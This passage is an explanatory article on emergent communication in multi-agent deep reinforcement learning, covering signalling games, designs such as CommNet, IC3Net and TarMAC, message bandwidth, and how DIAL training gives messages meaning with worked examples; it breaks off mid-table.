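# Emergent communication in multi-agent deep reinforcement learning: how agents learn their own signals and why training is costly

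## The setting: agents with partial views and a channel without fixed meanings

Emergent communication is signalling whose meaning develops while agents train on a task, rather than being fixed in advance. An agent here is a program that receives observations and chooses actions, such as the controller of a robot or a video game character. Two or more agents share a task, each lacks information that another has, and a channel carries messages between them. The messages mean nothing at first, but if training goes well, they come to depend on what the sender observes, and the receiver learns to act on them.

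Researchers study emergent communication for two reasons. Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2024), in *A survey of multi-agent deep reinforcement learning with communication*, distinguish work that uses messages to improve performance on tasks such as navigation, traffic and video games from work on how a language of symbols arises among interacting agents. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, write that artificial agents may help explain how human language evolved. The aims overlap in practice, since agents that learn to signal to solve a task may develop something like a language.

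Engineers can instead write the protocol by hand. A protocol is the sender's rule for choosing messages together with the receiver's rule for acting on them. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, give the example of KQML, a standard that specifies which messages software agents may exchange. Engineers who write a protocol know what each message means, but they have to know beforehand what will be worth communicating. Learning the protocol removes that requirement, but *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) notes that people find learned messages hard to interpret, at least when the messages are vectors of real numbers.

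### Rewards, policies and networks

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial, error and reward. At each time step t the agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets back a number, the reward rₜ, which is high when things go well. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, a weighted sum of the rewards from step t onwards:

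Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps later adds about 0.35 to the return. Nobody shows the agent the correct action, so it has to try different actions.

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy. The network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. A typical layer multiplies its input vector x by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector b and applies a simple nonlinear function f to each entry, which gives z = f(Wx + b). The next layer takes z as its input, and the last layer outputs, for example, a probability for each action. The vector z that an inner layer computes is called a hidden activation. Training shapes its entries into whatever helps the later layers, without a designer deciding what they stand for.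 Many agents use a recurrent network, which feeds a hidden activation from one time step into the next, so the vector serves as memory. Multi-agent deep reinforcement learning (MADRL) trains several such networks in one environment.

### An observer and a vehicle

Suppose a goal lies in one of four sectors (north, east, south or west), each with probability 1/4. An aerial observer sees which sector it is in. A ground vehicle must drive to the goal, but it cannot see the goal from its starting point and has time to try only one sector. This example comes from *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (Chauhan and Bera, 2026), which simulates it to test what protocols reinforcement learning can discover.

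Without a message, the vehicle can only guess, and it will be right about one time in four. Chauhan and Bera scripted such a vehicle, and it found the goal in 24 per cent of 512 episodes. If the observer sends one bit, the vehicle receives 0 or 1 and can match each value to one sector, so it succeeds at most half the time. Two bits give 2² = 4 messages, one for each sector: 00 for north, 01 for east, 10 for south and 11 for west. The vehicle can then always pick the right sector, and a third bit would not improve its choice.

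In the simulation, the goal lies up to 0.45 metres from the centre of its sector along each axis, so it is at most 0.64 metres away. The vehicle senses a goal within 0.7 metres, so it can find the goal alone once it reaches the centre, and the message can leave out the exact position. Chauhan and Bera prove more generally that the best message on a narrow channel depends on what affects the receiver's choice of action, and that a code designed to reproduce everything the sender observed wastes capacity.

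### The formal model

The standard model of such tasks is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and the agents' actions. "Partially observable" means the agents do not see the state itself, and "decentralised" means each acts on its own information. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) defines the model by nine components, which the table lists with slightly simplified symbols.

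| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| I | the agents | observer and vehicle |
| S | the possible states, with a distribution over starting states | both positions and the goal's location; each sector has probability 1/4 at the start |
| Aᵢ | the actions of agent i | for the vehicle, steering and driving |
| T(s, a, s′) | probability that joint action a leads from state s to state s′ | the physics of movement |
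| R(s, a) | one reward for the whole team | 1 on reaching the goal, minus a small cost per step |
| Ωᵢ | the observations agent i can receive | for the observer, these include the goal's sector |
| O | probability of each combination of observations, given the joint action and the new state | what the sensors pick up |
| H | the horizon, or number of steps | 160 |
| γ | the discount factor | a number from 0 to 1 |

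A single observation is often too little to act on, so agent i keeps a history hᵢ of its observations and actions. Its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) is the probability that it takes action aᵢ after history hᵢ. A solution is a joint policy, which consists of one πᵢ for each agent. The optimal joint policy has the highest expected return from the start.

Finding that optimum exactly is infeasible for all but small problems. Amato calculates that an agent with |A| actions and |Ω| possible observations has |A| to the power |Ω|ᴴ deterministic policies over H steps. Two actions, two observations and ten steps already give 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, a number with 309 digits. Goldman and Zilberstein show that communication does not make the worst case any easier. It can still make the achievable return much higher, as the vehicle example shows.

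To add messages, Goldman and Zilberstein extend the model to a Dec-POMDP-Com, which has an alphabet Σ of messages and a cost for sending them. Each agent needs a rule for sending as well as one for acting. *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (2011) defines the sending rule as a map from every possible sequence of observations and received messages to a message. If m₋ᵢ denotes the messages agent i receives from the others, its action policy becomes πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ, m₋ᵢ), and a second policy μᵢ(mᵢ | hᵢ, m₋ᵢ) chooses its outgoing message. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2026) uses this form of the action policy. In the example, the observer's μ turns a sector into one of four symbols, and the vehicle's π turns the symbol into a direction of travel.

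Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) brought this set-up to deep networks in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. At every step, each of their agents picks an environment action and a communication action. The message reaches the other agents and can affect the environment and the reward only through how they respond to it. In Foerster and colleagues' system, a message enters the receiver's network one step after the sender chose it, while Chauhan and Bera's model delivers it within the same step.

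Agents can also inform each other without a channel. Chauhan and Bera describe two robot arms holding one bar, where an arm that can sense the bar's motion can tell where its partner is steering and follow. Zhu and colleagues reserve the term "explicit communication" for messages that are separate from the task's actions, and most research on learned messages is about those. The observer and the vehicle have no such physical connection, so they can only inform each other through the channel.

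A predefined channel is a questionable starting point for explaining where communication comes from. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026) recounts an objection by Quinn, who worked on simulated evolution, that such a channel presupposes what it should explain. In Quinn's model, coordination behaviour became communicative without a dedicated channel. The objection applies much less to engineers who already have a radio and want to know what to send over it.

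### Lewis's signalling game

Without movement and time, the vehicle task becomes a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. As Skyrms (2008) describes it in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, nature picks a state, the sender sees it and sends a signal, and the receiver sees only the signal and picks an act. Each state has one correct act, which earns both players 1. Any other act earns both 0.

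With two states, two signals and two acts, the sender has four possible strategies and so does the receiver. If the states are equally likely and signals are free, the expected payoffs are these:

| Sender's strategy | signal 1 → act 1, signal 2 → act 2 | signal 1 → act 2, signal 2 → act 1 | always act 1 | always act 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| state 1 → signal 1, state 2 → signal 2 | **1** | 0 | ½ | ½ |
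| state 1 → signal 2, state 2 → signal 1 | 0 | **1** | ½ | ½ |
| always signal 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| always signal 2 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The two cells in bold are the signalling systems, in which the act always matches the state. They use opposite codes and earn the same reward. This holds for any number of signals, because relabelling the signals in the same way in both the sender's and the receiver's rules leaves every state leading to the same act. The four sectors therefore have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 perfect codes, and nothing in the task favours any of them. Both sides must settle on the same code. In the table, a sender from one signalling system and a receiver from the other get every case wrong, which is worse than guessing.

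An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. The signalling systems are equilibria, and so are the four cells at the bottom right, where the sender ignores the state and the receiver ignores the signal. Skyrms calls these four pooling equilibria. The sender gains nothing by becoming informative if the receiver always picks act 1, and the receiver gains nothing by using the signal if the sender always sends signal 1. The payoff in a pooling equilibrium is ½, the same as for guessing.

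Pooling is a weaker equilibrium than a signalling system, however. A player loses by departing alone from a signalling system but not from pooling in this game, so a population can drift away from pooling. Skyrms reports results for the replicator dynamics, a model of evolution in which strategies spread when they do better than average (it is also a limiting case of reinforcement learning). In the game with two equally likely states, almost every starting population ends in a signalling system. When one state is much more likely than the other, some populations stay in pooling. Pooling can be even harder to leave if using signals lowers the players' payoffs. In one of Skyrms's examples, a player who departs alone from pooling does lose, because sending one of the signals lowers the sender's payoff by 0.3 and attending to signals lowers the receiver's by 0.1, in a game where one state has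 probability 1/3.

With more states, the agents can settle into partial pooling. Suppose the observer has separate symbols for north and east, sends a third symbol for both south and west, and never uses the fourth. The vehicle reads the third symbol as south and would read the fourth the same way, so they succeed three times in four. The observer gains nothing by sending the fourth symbol for west, because the vehicle would still go south, and the vehicle gains nothing by reinterpreting a symbol it never receives. Skyrms notes that even with three equally likely states, a non-negligible share of starting populations ends up in partial pooling, although the players' interests coincide completely.

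### Training together, acting apart

The vehicle will have to act on its own sensors and the messages it receives, but its designers can use more information to train it. Under centralised training with decentralised execution, the training algorithm may use information from all the agents, and each agent later acts alone. Amato remarks that nobody has formally defined this approach, and counts as centralised anything that helps during learning and is missing during execution. In a simulator, for example, the algorithm can read the true sector and the weights of both networks. Agents ordinarily exchange nothing once training ends, but Pina and colleagues point out that agents with a channel keep broadcasting what they sense while they carry out the task.

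Parameter sharing is a simple form of centralised training in which several agents use the same network weights. The agents can still behave differently because each has its own observations and history, and designers often add an agent's number to its input so that it can specialise. Foerster and colleagues found the method attractive because it leaves far fewer weights to learn, which speeds up training. It works best for agents with the same kinds of observations and actions, though Amato cites work that extends it to different kinds of agents, such as an observer and a vehicle.

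Designers also have to choose between discrete and continuous messages. A discrete message, like the two-bit code for the sectors, is a symbol or string of symbols from a finite set, and one symbol out of K carries at most log₂K bits. A continuous message is a vector of real numbers and usually has far more capacity. For example, 64 numbers stored at 32 bits each take up 2,048 bits, about a thousand times what the vehicle needs. In *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticise most early neural systems for assuming real-valued messages when actual networks typically carry discrete data at a limited rate. One of Foerster and colleagues' methods handles this limit by letting agents send real numbers during training and converting these into discrete symbols for execution.

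The choice also affects how separate the agents are. Lazaridou and Baroni observe that with discrete symbols, each agent has to treat the other as part of its environment, without access to the other's internal workings. A continuous vector passed between two networks amounts to one more layer of activations in a single large network containing both, and the sender can fill that vector directly from its own hidden layer.

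## How agents pass hidden activations to one another

The simplest continuous message is the sender's unmodified hidden activation. In *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016) connected a team of agents this way and called the network CommNet. Most later designs still build the message from a hidden vector, but change which agents send, which receive, or how the receiver combines messages.

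### Averaging hidden vectors

*Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication* (2023) divides CommNet into an encoding model, a communication model and a decoding model. For a team of J agents, the computation in one time step runs as follows:

1. Each agent's encoder, usually a single layer, turns its observation into a hidden vector h.
2. Each agent sends h to the others and receives c, the average of the other J − 1 hidden vectors.
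3. Each agent computes a new hidden vector from h and c.
4. The agents repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.
5. Each agent's decoder turns the last hidden vector into a probability for every action, and the agent draws its action from these.

In the simplest version, step 3 is one layer:

h_next = f(H h + C c)

The matrix H weights the agent's own vector, C weights the average it received, and f is the layer's nonlinear function. Training sets the entries of H and C, which all agents share. Dividing by J − 1 keeps c at the same scale however many agents are present, so agents can join or leave while the system runs. The order in which the vectors arrive does not affect c.

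CommNet is also a single large network with restricted weights. Stacking the agents' vectors makes each round one layer whose weight matrix has H in every diagonal block and C/(J − 1) in every other block. Training can therefore use the receiver's errors to correct a sender's weights, an approach that Foerster and colleagues developed in the same year. The agents can still run on separate machines. In *TarMAC*, Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018) describe CommNet as a central controller but point out that each agent needs only its own vector and the average of the incoming ones.

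Here is one round with three agents and two-number vectors. H is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and C is half the identity, which halves it.

| Agent | Own vector h | Average received c | H h + C c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 1) | (1.25, 0.5) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1.25) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.25, 1.25) |

Agent 1 averages the other two agents' vectors, (0, 1) and (1, 1), to get (0.5, 1). It halves that to (0.25, 0.5), adds its own vector, (1, 0), and applies f to the sum, (1.25, 0.5). A common choice of f replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves this sum unchanged. In a second round, agent 1 would receive (0.875, 1.25), the average of the other two agents' new vectors. That average includes some of agent 1's own first vector, because agents 2 and 3 have already mixed it into theirs.

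### What the average discards

Agent 1 would have received the same (0.5, 1) if agents 2 and 3 had swapped vectors, if both had sent (0.5, 1), or if one had sent (0, 0) and the other (1, 2). It therefore can't tell from the average what either agent sent. Suppose an entry holds a car's position along a road. Cars at positions 2 and 8 produce the same average as two cars at position 5, so a driver about to pass position 5 can't tell from the average whether the road there is clear.

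A wide vector can avoid this problem. If the encoder gives each stretch of road its own entry and sets it to 1 where the car is, the average shows which stretches are occupied, though not by which car. The architecture doesn't force the encoder to do this, so the encoder has to learn it during training. Averaging also weights every sender equally, so in a team of 20, each message makes up a nineteenth of what the receiver gets, even when only one message matters.

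### The first experiments

Sukhbaatar and colleagues began with a lever game. The game draws five agents at random from a pool of 500, and each sees only its own number. The agents then simultaneously pull one of five levers each, and the reward is proportional to how many different levers they pull. They can earn the full reward if the lowest-numbered agent pulls the first lever, the next lowest the second, and so on, but this requires each agent to know how its number ranks among the five.

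An average can carry that information. If one entry is 1 for every agent numbered above 250 and 0 for the rest, an average of 0.75 over the other four agents means that three of them have numbers above 250. With enough such entries, an agent can work out its rank.

CommNet agents trained by reinforcement learning pulled 94 per cent of the levers on average, and those shown the correct lever for each agent during training pulled 99 per cent. Without messages, the same network averaged 59 per cent under both kinds of training. Five agents choosing at random would average 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵), so the agents without messages probably favoured some levers over others.

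The second test, the traffic junction, became a standard benchmark. Up to ten cars cross a four-way junction on a 14 × 14 grid, each on a fixed route, and at every step a car either moves forward one cell or brakes. A car sees only the 3 × 3 cells around it but can send messages to all the others. A collision incurs a 10-point penalty, and each car loses a little more for every step it has spent on the grid, which discourages stopping for good. A 40-step run fails if any cars collide. The table gives failure rates in per cent, with the standard deviation over five training runs, for three kinds of network inside each agent. An LSTM is a recurrent network that can retain information for longer.

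| Network inside each car | No messages | One fully connected network | Discrete symbols | CommNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 20.6 ± 14.1 | 12.5 ± 4.4 | 15.8 ± 9.3 | 2.2 ± 0.6 |
| Simple recurrent | 19.5 ± 4.5 | 34.8 ± 19.7 | 15.2 ± 2.1 | 7.6 ± 1.4 |
| LSTM | 9.4 ± 5.6 | 4.8 ± 2.4 | 8.4 ± 3.4 | 1.6 ± 1.0 |

The fully connected network has separate weights for every pair of agents, so for a fixed team it can represent anything CommNet can. It still failed more often than CommNet, and in its simple recurrent form it did worse than cars that exchanged no messages. CommNet's restricted weights probably made a good solution easier to find.

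CommNet's advantage shrank on a harder map with four linked junctions and up to 20 cars. It failed in 22.5 per cent of runs there, compared with 26.9 per cent for cars without messages, both with standard deviations of about 6 points. A variant that averaged only over cars within range failed in 21.1 per cent.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues also recorded the vectors each car sent to the others, after multiplication by C. Many were close to zero even when the hidden vector behind them was not, so the cars were often nearly silent. The researchers suggest this may be because the cars share a channel, and messages would be unintelligible if every car sent one at once.

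### Giving agents an order

CommNet treats agents as interchangeable, so two agents with the same observation and the same weights have the same action probabilities, which is a problem when exactly one of them should give way. *Multiagent Bidirectionally-Coordinated Nets* (Peng, Wen and colleagues, 2017) puts the agents in a fixed order instead. In its design, BiCNet, a recurrent network passes its hidden activation from each agent to the next rather than from one time step to the next, and a second pass runs in the opposite direction. An agent's place in the order gives it a role, which can break ties between equally good joint actions.

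In one small game, each agent sees a random number between −10 and 10 and has to state the sum of everyone's numbers. When three BiCNet agents played with a link that carried a single value, agent 1 passed a higher value when its number was higher, and agent 2 passed agent 3 a value that rose with the sum of the first two numbers. With 20 agents, BiCNet's average error was 3.12 and CommNet's was 3.88, although CommNet should suit this game well because an agent can calculate the sum from its own number and the average of the others.

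Peng and colleagues also compared the two designs in five battles from the video game StarCraft, with 100 test games each. With 10 marines against 13 zerglings, BiCNet won 64 per cent of games and CommNet won 44 per cent. In the other four battles, their win rates differed by no more than six percentage points, which is too small a difference to be reliable over 100 games.

The order is also a weakness, because somebody has to choose it and information from one end of the line has to pass through every agent in between to reach the other. Jiang, Dun and colleagues (2018), in *Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the order of the inputs severely affects performance and that the second pass only reduces the problem.

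### Deciding when to speak

CommNet agents broadcast in every round, and they can fall silent only by learning to send something close to zero. Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, added an explicit switch. In their design, IC3Net, each agent computes a gate g from its hidden vector, with g = 1 for sending and g = 0 for silence, and the message to agent j becomes

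cⱼ = C × (sum of gᵢhᵢ over the other agents i) / (J − 1)

If agent 3 in the worked example stays silent, agent 1's average is (0, 0.5) instead of (0.5, 1). The sum is still divided by J − 1, so staying silent has the same effect as sending zeros.

The gate matters most when interests conflict. Singh and colleagues trained predators with poor vision to find a stationary prey on a grid. They trained the prey at the same time, rewarding it for every step until a predator arrived. The prey learned not to communicate, whether the predators were rewarded for cooperating or for competing. Cooperating predators communicated almost all the time, while competing ones did so mainly before they had reached the prey, when sharing information could still speed up their own search.

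IC3Net also changed the reward, and this change explains more of its benchmark results. CommNet trains every agent on the team's average reward, while IC3Net trains each agent on its own reward, which makes it easier to attribute parts of the outcome to the agent that caused them. In a traffic junction task where cars cannot see anything around them, IC3Net succeeded in 89.3 per cent of runs on the medium map and CommNet in 54.3 per cent. On the hard map, the figures were 72.4 and 50.2 per cent. Singh and colleagues kept the gate open throughout this task, so the gains cannot come from learning when to communicate.

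With ten predators on a 20 × 20 grid and a limit of 80 steps per episode, IC3Net needed 52.4 steps to finish, CommNet needed 76.5, and agents without messages needed 75.0. CommNet's messages therefore gave no measurable benefit at that size. Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Communication from Policy*, retested IC3Net's gate in fully cooperative tasks and found that it stayed effectively open, so it can't be relied on to save bandwidth in a cooperative team.

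### Deciding whom to heed

The gate settles whether an agent sends, but the receiver still averages whatever arrives. TarMAC, the design by Das and colleagues, replaces the plain average with a weighted one and lets both sides influence the weights. Every message has two parts: a signature k, which reflects whom the message might concern, and a value v, which holds the content. The receiver computes a query q from its hidden vector, reflecting what it needs. Agent j weights the message from agent i by

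αⱼᵢ = exp(qⱼ·kᵢ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qⱼ·kₗ / √d)

and receives

cⱼ = Σᵢ αⱼᵢvᵢ

The dot product q·k multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when query and signature point the same way. Each vector has d entries, with d = 16 in the experiments. The exponentials make the weights positive, and dividing by their sum makes the weights add up to 1. This mechanism is called attention.

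In the worked example, suppose the values are the old hidden vectors and each signature and query has one entry. Agent 1's query is 2, agent 2's signature is 0 and agent 3's is 1. TarMAC also includes agent 1's message to itself, but this example omits it. The scores for agents 2 and 3 are then 0 and 2, which give weights of 0.12 and 0.88. Agent 1 now receives (0.88, 1), which is closer to agent 3's vector, (1, 1), than the plain average of (0.5, 1) was.

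Das and colleagues tested the mechanism with four agents looking for coloured shapes in a large image, each seeing only a small patch. When all four were looking for red, attention and plain averaging both succeeded in 89.5 per cent of runs. When the agents had different targets, attention succeeded in 85.8 per cent and averaging in 82.4 per cent, each with an error of over 2 points. In one recorded run, an agent looking for blue began to attend to a teammate that was passing over blue, and then travelled there. The gain from attention makes sense, since selective listening can only help if agents need different things, but it is modest.

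The hard traffic junction gave a clearer result:

| Design | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No messages | 74.1 ± 3.9% |
| CommNet | 78.9 ± 3.4% |
| TarMAC, one round | 84.6 ± 3.2% |
| TarMAC, two rounds | 97.1 ± 1.6% |

The second round of communication improved the success rate more than attention did. It lets a car revise its vector after hearing from the others and send the new version before anyone moves. A third round brought no further improvement. These rates are not comparable with those of Singh and colleagues, whose cars could see nothing outside their own cell. That is why CommNet scores only 50.2 per cent in their experiment but 78.9 per cent in this one, although both describe their maps as hard.

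*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) classes TarMAC as targeted communication, in which agents choose whom to address, as opposed to broadcasting to everyone or sending to fixed neighbours. But TarMAC targets messages only through the weights. Every agent still broadcasts its signature and value to the whole team, and a receiver needs all the signatures before it can decide what to ignore. Das and colleagues consider the design unsuitable for competitive games because no weight is exactly zero, so a little of each message would leak to opponents. For such games they combined it with IC3Net's gate, which cut the search on the 20 × 20 grid from 52.4 to 41.7 steps, and to 35.6 with a second round of communication.

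### Talking only to neighbours

A team can also limit who receives a message. In graph-based designs, each agent is a node, an edge joins two agents that can communicate, and an agent combines only its neighbours' vectors. The CommNet variant that averaged over cars within range worked this way. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (2026) explains the usual next step, graph attention networks, which learn a weight for each neighbour. Ordinary graph networks take a mean or a sum and so treat all neighbours alike.

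Information can still reach agents that have no direct link to its source. Suppose A can send to B and B can send to C, but A cannot send to C. After the first round, B's vector contains some information from A, which B passes to C in the second round. Each extra round extends the reach by one link but requires another transmission, and some of A's information may be lost when B mixes it with other information.

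Jiang and colleagues built such a system, called DGN, with attention over each agent's neighbours, and tested it with parts removed. In their battle game, 20 agents fight 12 stronger enemies. The full system earned a mean reward of 0.91. It earned 0.84 without a training term that keeps the attention weights steady from one step to the next, and 0.50 when a plain mean also replaced attention, so much of the reward depended on the weights. CommNet, which takes a plain mean over the whole team, earned 0.03, and its agents mostly ran away or huddled together.

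In another of their games, performance improved as the number of neighbours each agent heard from rose from one to three, but with four it fell to about the same level as with one. Local communication also allows a team to grow after training. Jiang and colleagues trained DGN to route 20 data packets through a network and then ran it with more packets and no retraining. DGN delivered the packets faster than a rule that always takes the shortest path, until there were more than 140 and the network was completely congested.

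### What the messages cost to send

IC3Net's hidden vectors hold 128 numbers. If ten agents each broadcast such a vector in two rounds, at 32 bits per number, the team sends 10 × 128 × 32 × 2 = 81,920 bits per time step. If each agent had to send its vector to the other nine separately, the total would be nine times as high.

| Message from each of ten agents | Bits per message | Rounds | Bits per time step |
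|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden vector of 128 numbers | 4,096 | 2 | 81,920 |
| TarMAC signature (16 numbers) and value (32 numbers) | 1,536 | 2 | 30,720 |
| TarMAC signature and a one-number value | 544 | 2 | 10,880 |
| One of four symbols | 2 | 1 | 20 |

The symbols take two bits, as does the observer's code for the four sectors, and the hidden vectors take 4,096 times as many. A car at a busy junction may need to know more than the vehicle did, but much of the vector's capacity seems to be unused. Das and colleagues found that TarMAC did almost as well at the hard traffic junction with a one-number value as with 64 numbers, and that a second round of communication helped far more than a longer message.

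To compare designs fairly, Canesse and colleagues propose giving each agent a budget β and requiring that σ × k × d ≤ β. Here σ is the share of the team that the agent sends to, k is the number of rounds, and d is how many numbers each message contains. An agent that broadcasts 128 numbers to the whole team in each of two rounds needs a β of at least 256. If it sends to only a quarter of the team, its messages can be four times as long within the same budget.

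### Sending less

Agents can communicate less if one round of messages achieves what would otherwise take two. In *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yu and Zhong (2025) kept the architectures unchanged and added two penalties to the training objective. The first is lower when a few entries carry most of a message, and the second when different agents send different vectors. The table shows success rates for three of the five designs they tested, in a traffic junction with five cars.

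| Design | One round | Two rounds | One round with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| TarMAC | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| IC3Net | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The penalties improved CommNet's performance as much as a second round of communication did, so using them instead of that round would halve the traffic. Each message still contains as many numbers as before. TarMAC took longer to train with the penalties, levelling off after 1,300 epochs instead of 480. These results come from one small task, and the gains may differ with 20 cars.

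Another way is to shorten the vector, but in designs such as CommNet this also limits the agent's own decisions. The same vector serves as the message and as the agent's basis for choosing actions, so cutting it from 128 numbers to 8 leaves the agent with only 8 numbers to decide with. In SLIM, a system by Canesse and colleagues, a small extra layer compresses the hidden vector into a short message, while the agent's own policy keeps the full vector. Receivers store past messages and apply attention over all of them. The earlier TarMAC also uses a separate message, but its messages arrive one time step late, while SLIM's arrive before the agents act. Across four benchmarks, Canesse and colleagues report only marginal losses in performance as they reduced the communication budget.

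Other recent systems compress messages after computing them or design them for limited bandwidth. Pina and colleagues build messages with attention, compress them with the discrete cosine transform, which is standard in image compression, and decompress them on arrival. In *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth*, Vindbjerg, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train agents for a channel that may deliver only the first part of each message. The sender learns to produce the message piece by piece so that the beginning is useful without the rest. In a simulated inspection task, the agents' average return was only competitive with that of other methods, but their performance was more reliable when bandwidth was tightest.

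The largest measured reduction in communication comes from a method that sends no hidden activations. In *HiComm* (Zhao, Jha and colleagues, 2026), the receiver picks a topic, then the teammate best placed to answer, and that teammate returns one unaltered entry from its own observation. In a computer network under attack, for example, the topic might be a group of machines and the answer the data on one of them. The method matched or beat earlier learned protocols while cutting the volume each receiver took in over an episode by a factor of up to 23. It needs observations that are already sorted into groups and items, such as a list of machines rather than a raw camera image. The agents also have less to learn, since the environment fixes what each returned entry means and they learn only what to ask for and whom to ask.

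## How training gives a message its meaning

Foerster and colleagues compared two ways of training agents to send useful messages. In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), the sender treats messages as actions and learns which to send from reward alone. In differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), training passes the receiver's error back through the channel to adjust the sender's weights, as in CommNet.

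### Learning from reward or from the receiver's error

Both methods use Q-learning, in which a network estimates a Q-value for each action: the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. After each step, the training algorithm compares the estimate Q with a target:

y = r + γ × (highest Q-value at the next step)

Training then adjusts the weights to lower the squared error (y − Q)². The agent normally takes the action with the highest Q-value, but in Foerster and colleagues' experiments it picked an action at random 5 per cent of the time to explore.

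A RIAL agent has a second set of Q-values for its messages. If the aerial observer sends 01 for east and the vehicle finds the goal, the observer's Q-value for sending 01 in that situation rises. If the vehicle misreads 01 and drives south, the Q-value falls, even though the message was as good as any other. Either way, the observer learns nothing about the three messages it did not send. Foerster and colleagues also had to switch off experience replay, the common practice of storing old episodes and training on them again, because old episodes show how a partner used to behave.

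In DIAL, the sender outputs a real number for each bit of the message, and during training these numbers enter the receiver's network like any other activation. The algorithm calculates how a small change in each number would have changed the receiver's error, and adjusts the sender to reduce that error. After training, the agents send only bits. DIAL also needs fewer outputs than RIAL for long messages. A four-bit message takes four outputs in DIAL, while RIAL needs a Q-value for each of the 16 possible messages.

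### One update in DIAL

The gradient of the error with respect to a weight is the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Because a network computes in stages, the chain rule of calculus gives the gradient as a product of one rate per stage. Let w be a weight in the sender, m the sender's output, m̂ the value that arrives, Q the receiver's estimate for the action it took, and L = (y − Q)² the error. Then:

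dL/dw = dL/dQ × dQ/dm̂ × dm̂/dm × dm/dw

The receiver supplies the first two factors, the channel the next one, and the sender the last.

Here is one update in a game with two states. The sender sees x = 1 in state 1 and x = −1 in state 0, and outputs m = wx. The channel squeezes m into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function, m̂ = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The receiver estimates the value of act 1 as Q = vm̂. At the start, w = 0.2 and v = 0.5. The state is 1, and the receiver picks act 1 and earns a reward of 1. The game then ends, so the target for Q is y = 1.

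1. The sender outputs m = 0.2, the receiver gets m̂ = 0.550, and its estimate is Q = 0.275.
2. The error changes with the estimate at the rate dL/dQ = −2(1 − 0.275) = −1.450.
3. The estimate changes with the message at the rate dQ/dm̂ = v = 0.5.
4. The channel's rate is dm̂/dm = m̂(1 − m̂) = 0.248, and the sender's is dm/dw = x = 1.
5. The product is −0.179. With a step size of 0.1, w rises from 0.2 to 0.218.

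The receiver learns from the same error. Its gradient is dL/dv = −1.450 × 0.550 = −0.797, so v rises from 0.5 to 0.580. The next time state 1 comes up, the receiver's estimate for act 1 will be 0.321, which is closer to the true reward.

The sign of the receiver's weight v determines whether the sender's weight w rises or falls. If v had been −0.5, the same reward would have lowered w, so the sender shifts towards whichever code the receiver is already more likely to use. If v had been 0, the sender's gradient would also have been 0.

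In longer tasks, a message can also change what the receiver later sends to others. DIAL works backwards from the last step and adds up these effects, so a message can get credit for a reward that arrives many steps later.

### How a chance correlation becomes a convention

Agents that learn from reward alone depend on each other in a similar way. In Lewis's game with two equally likely states, 1 and 0, the sender emits signal 1 with probability p in state 1 and q in state 0. The receiver picks act 1 with probability a after signal 1 and b after signal 0.

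In state 1, the receiver picks the correct act with probability pa + (1 − p)b. In state 0, it picks act 1, which is now wrong, with probability qa + (1 − q)b. The expected success J is the average over the two states:

J = ½[pa + (1 − p)b] + ½[1 − qa − (1 − q)b] = (1 + (p − q)(a − b)) / 2

The difference p − q measures how much the signal depends on the state, and a − b how much the act depends on the signal. Success rises above one half only if both differences are positive or both are negative, which correspond to the two opposite codes. The gradients are:

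∂J/∂p = (a − b)/2 and ∂J/∂q = −(a − b)/2

∂J/∂a = (p − q)/2 and ∂J/∂b = −(p − q)/2

If the receiver ignores the signal, a equals b and both of the sender's gradients are zero. If the sender ignores the state, p equals q and both of the receiver's gradients are zero. When both happen at once, neither agent's policy changes, and they stay in a pooling equilibrium.

But random starting weights make exact equality unlikely. With a step size of η, each update adds η(a − b) to p − q, and η(p − q) to a − b. Each step therefore multiplies the sum of the two differences by 1 + η and the gap between them by 1 − η. The table shows two agents with η = 0.5 that start with p = 0.52, q = 0.48, a = 0.49 and b = 0.51. At first they lean towards opposite codes, so they do very slightly worse than guessing.

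| Step | p − q | a − b | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | −0.020 | 49.96% |
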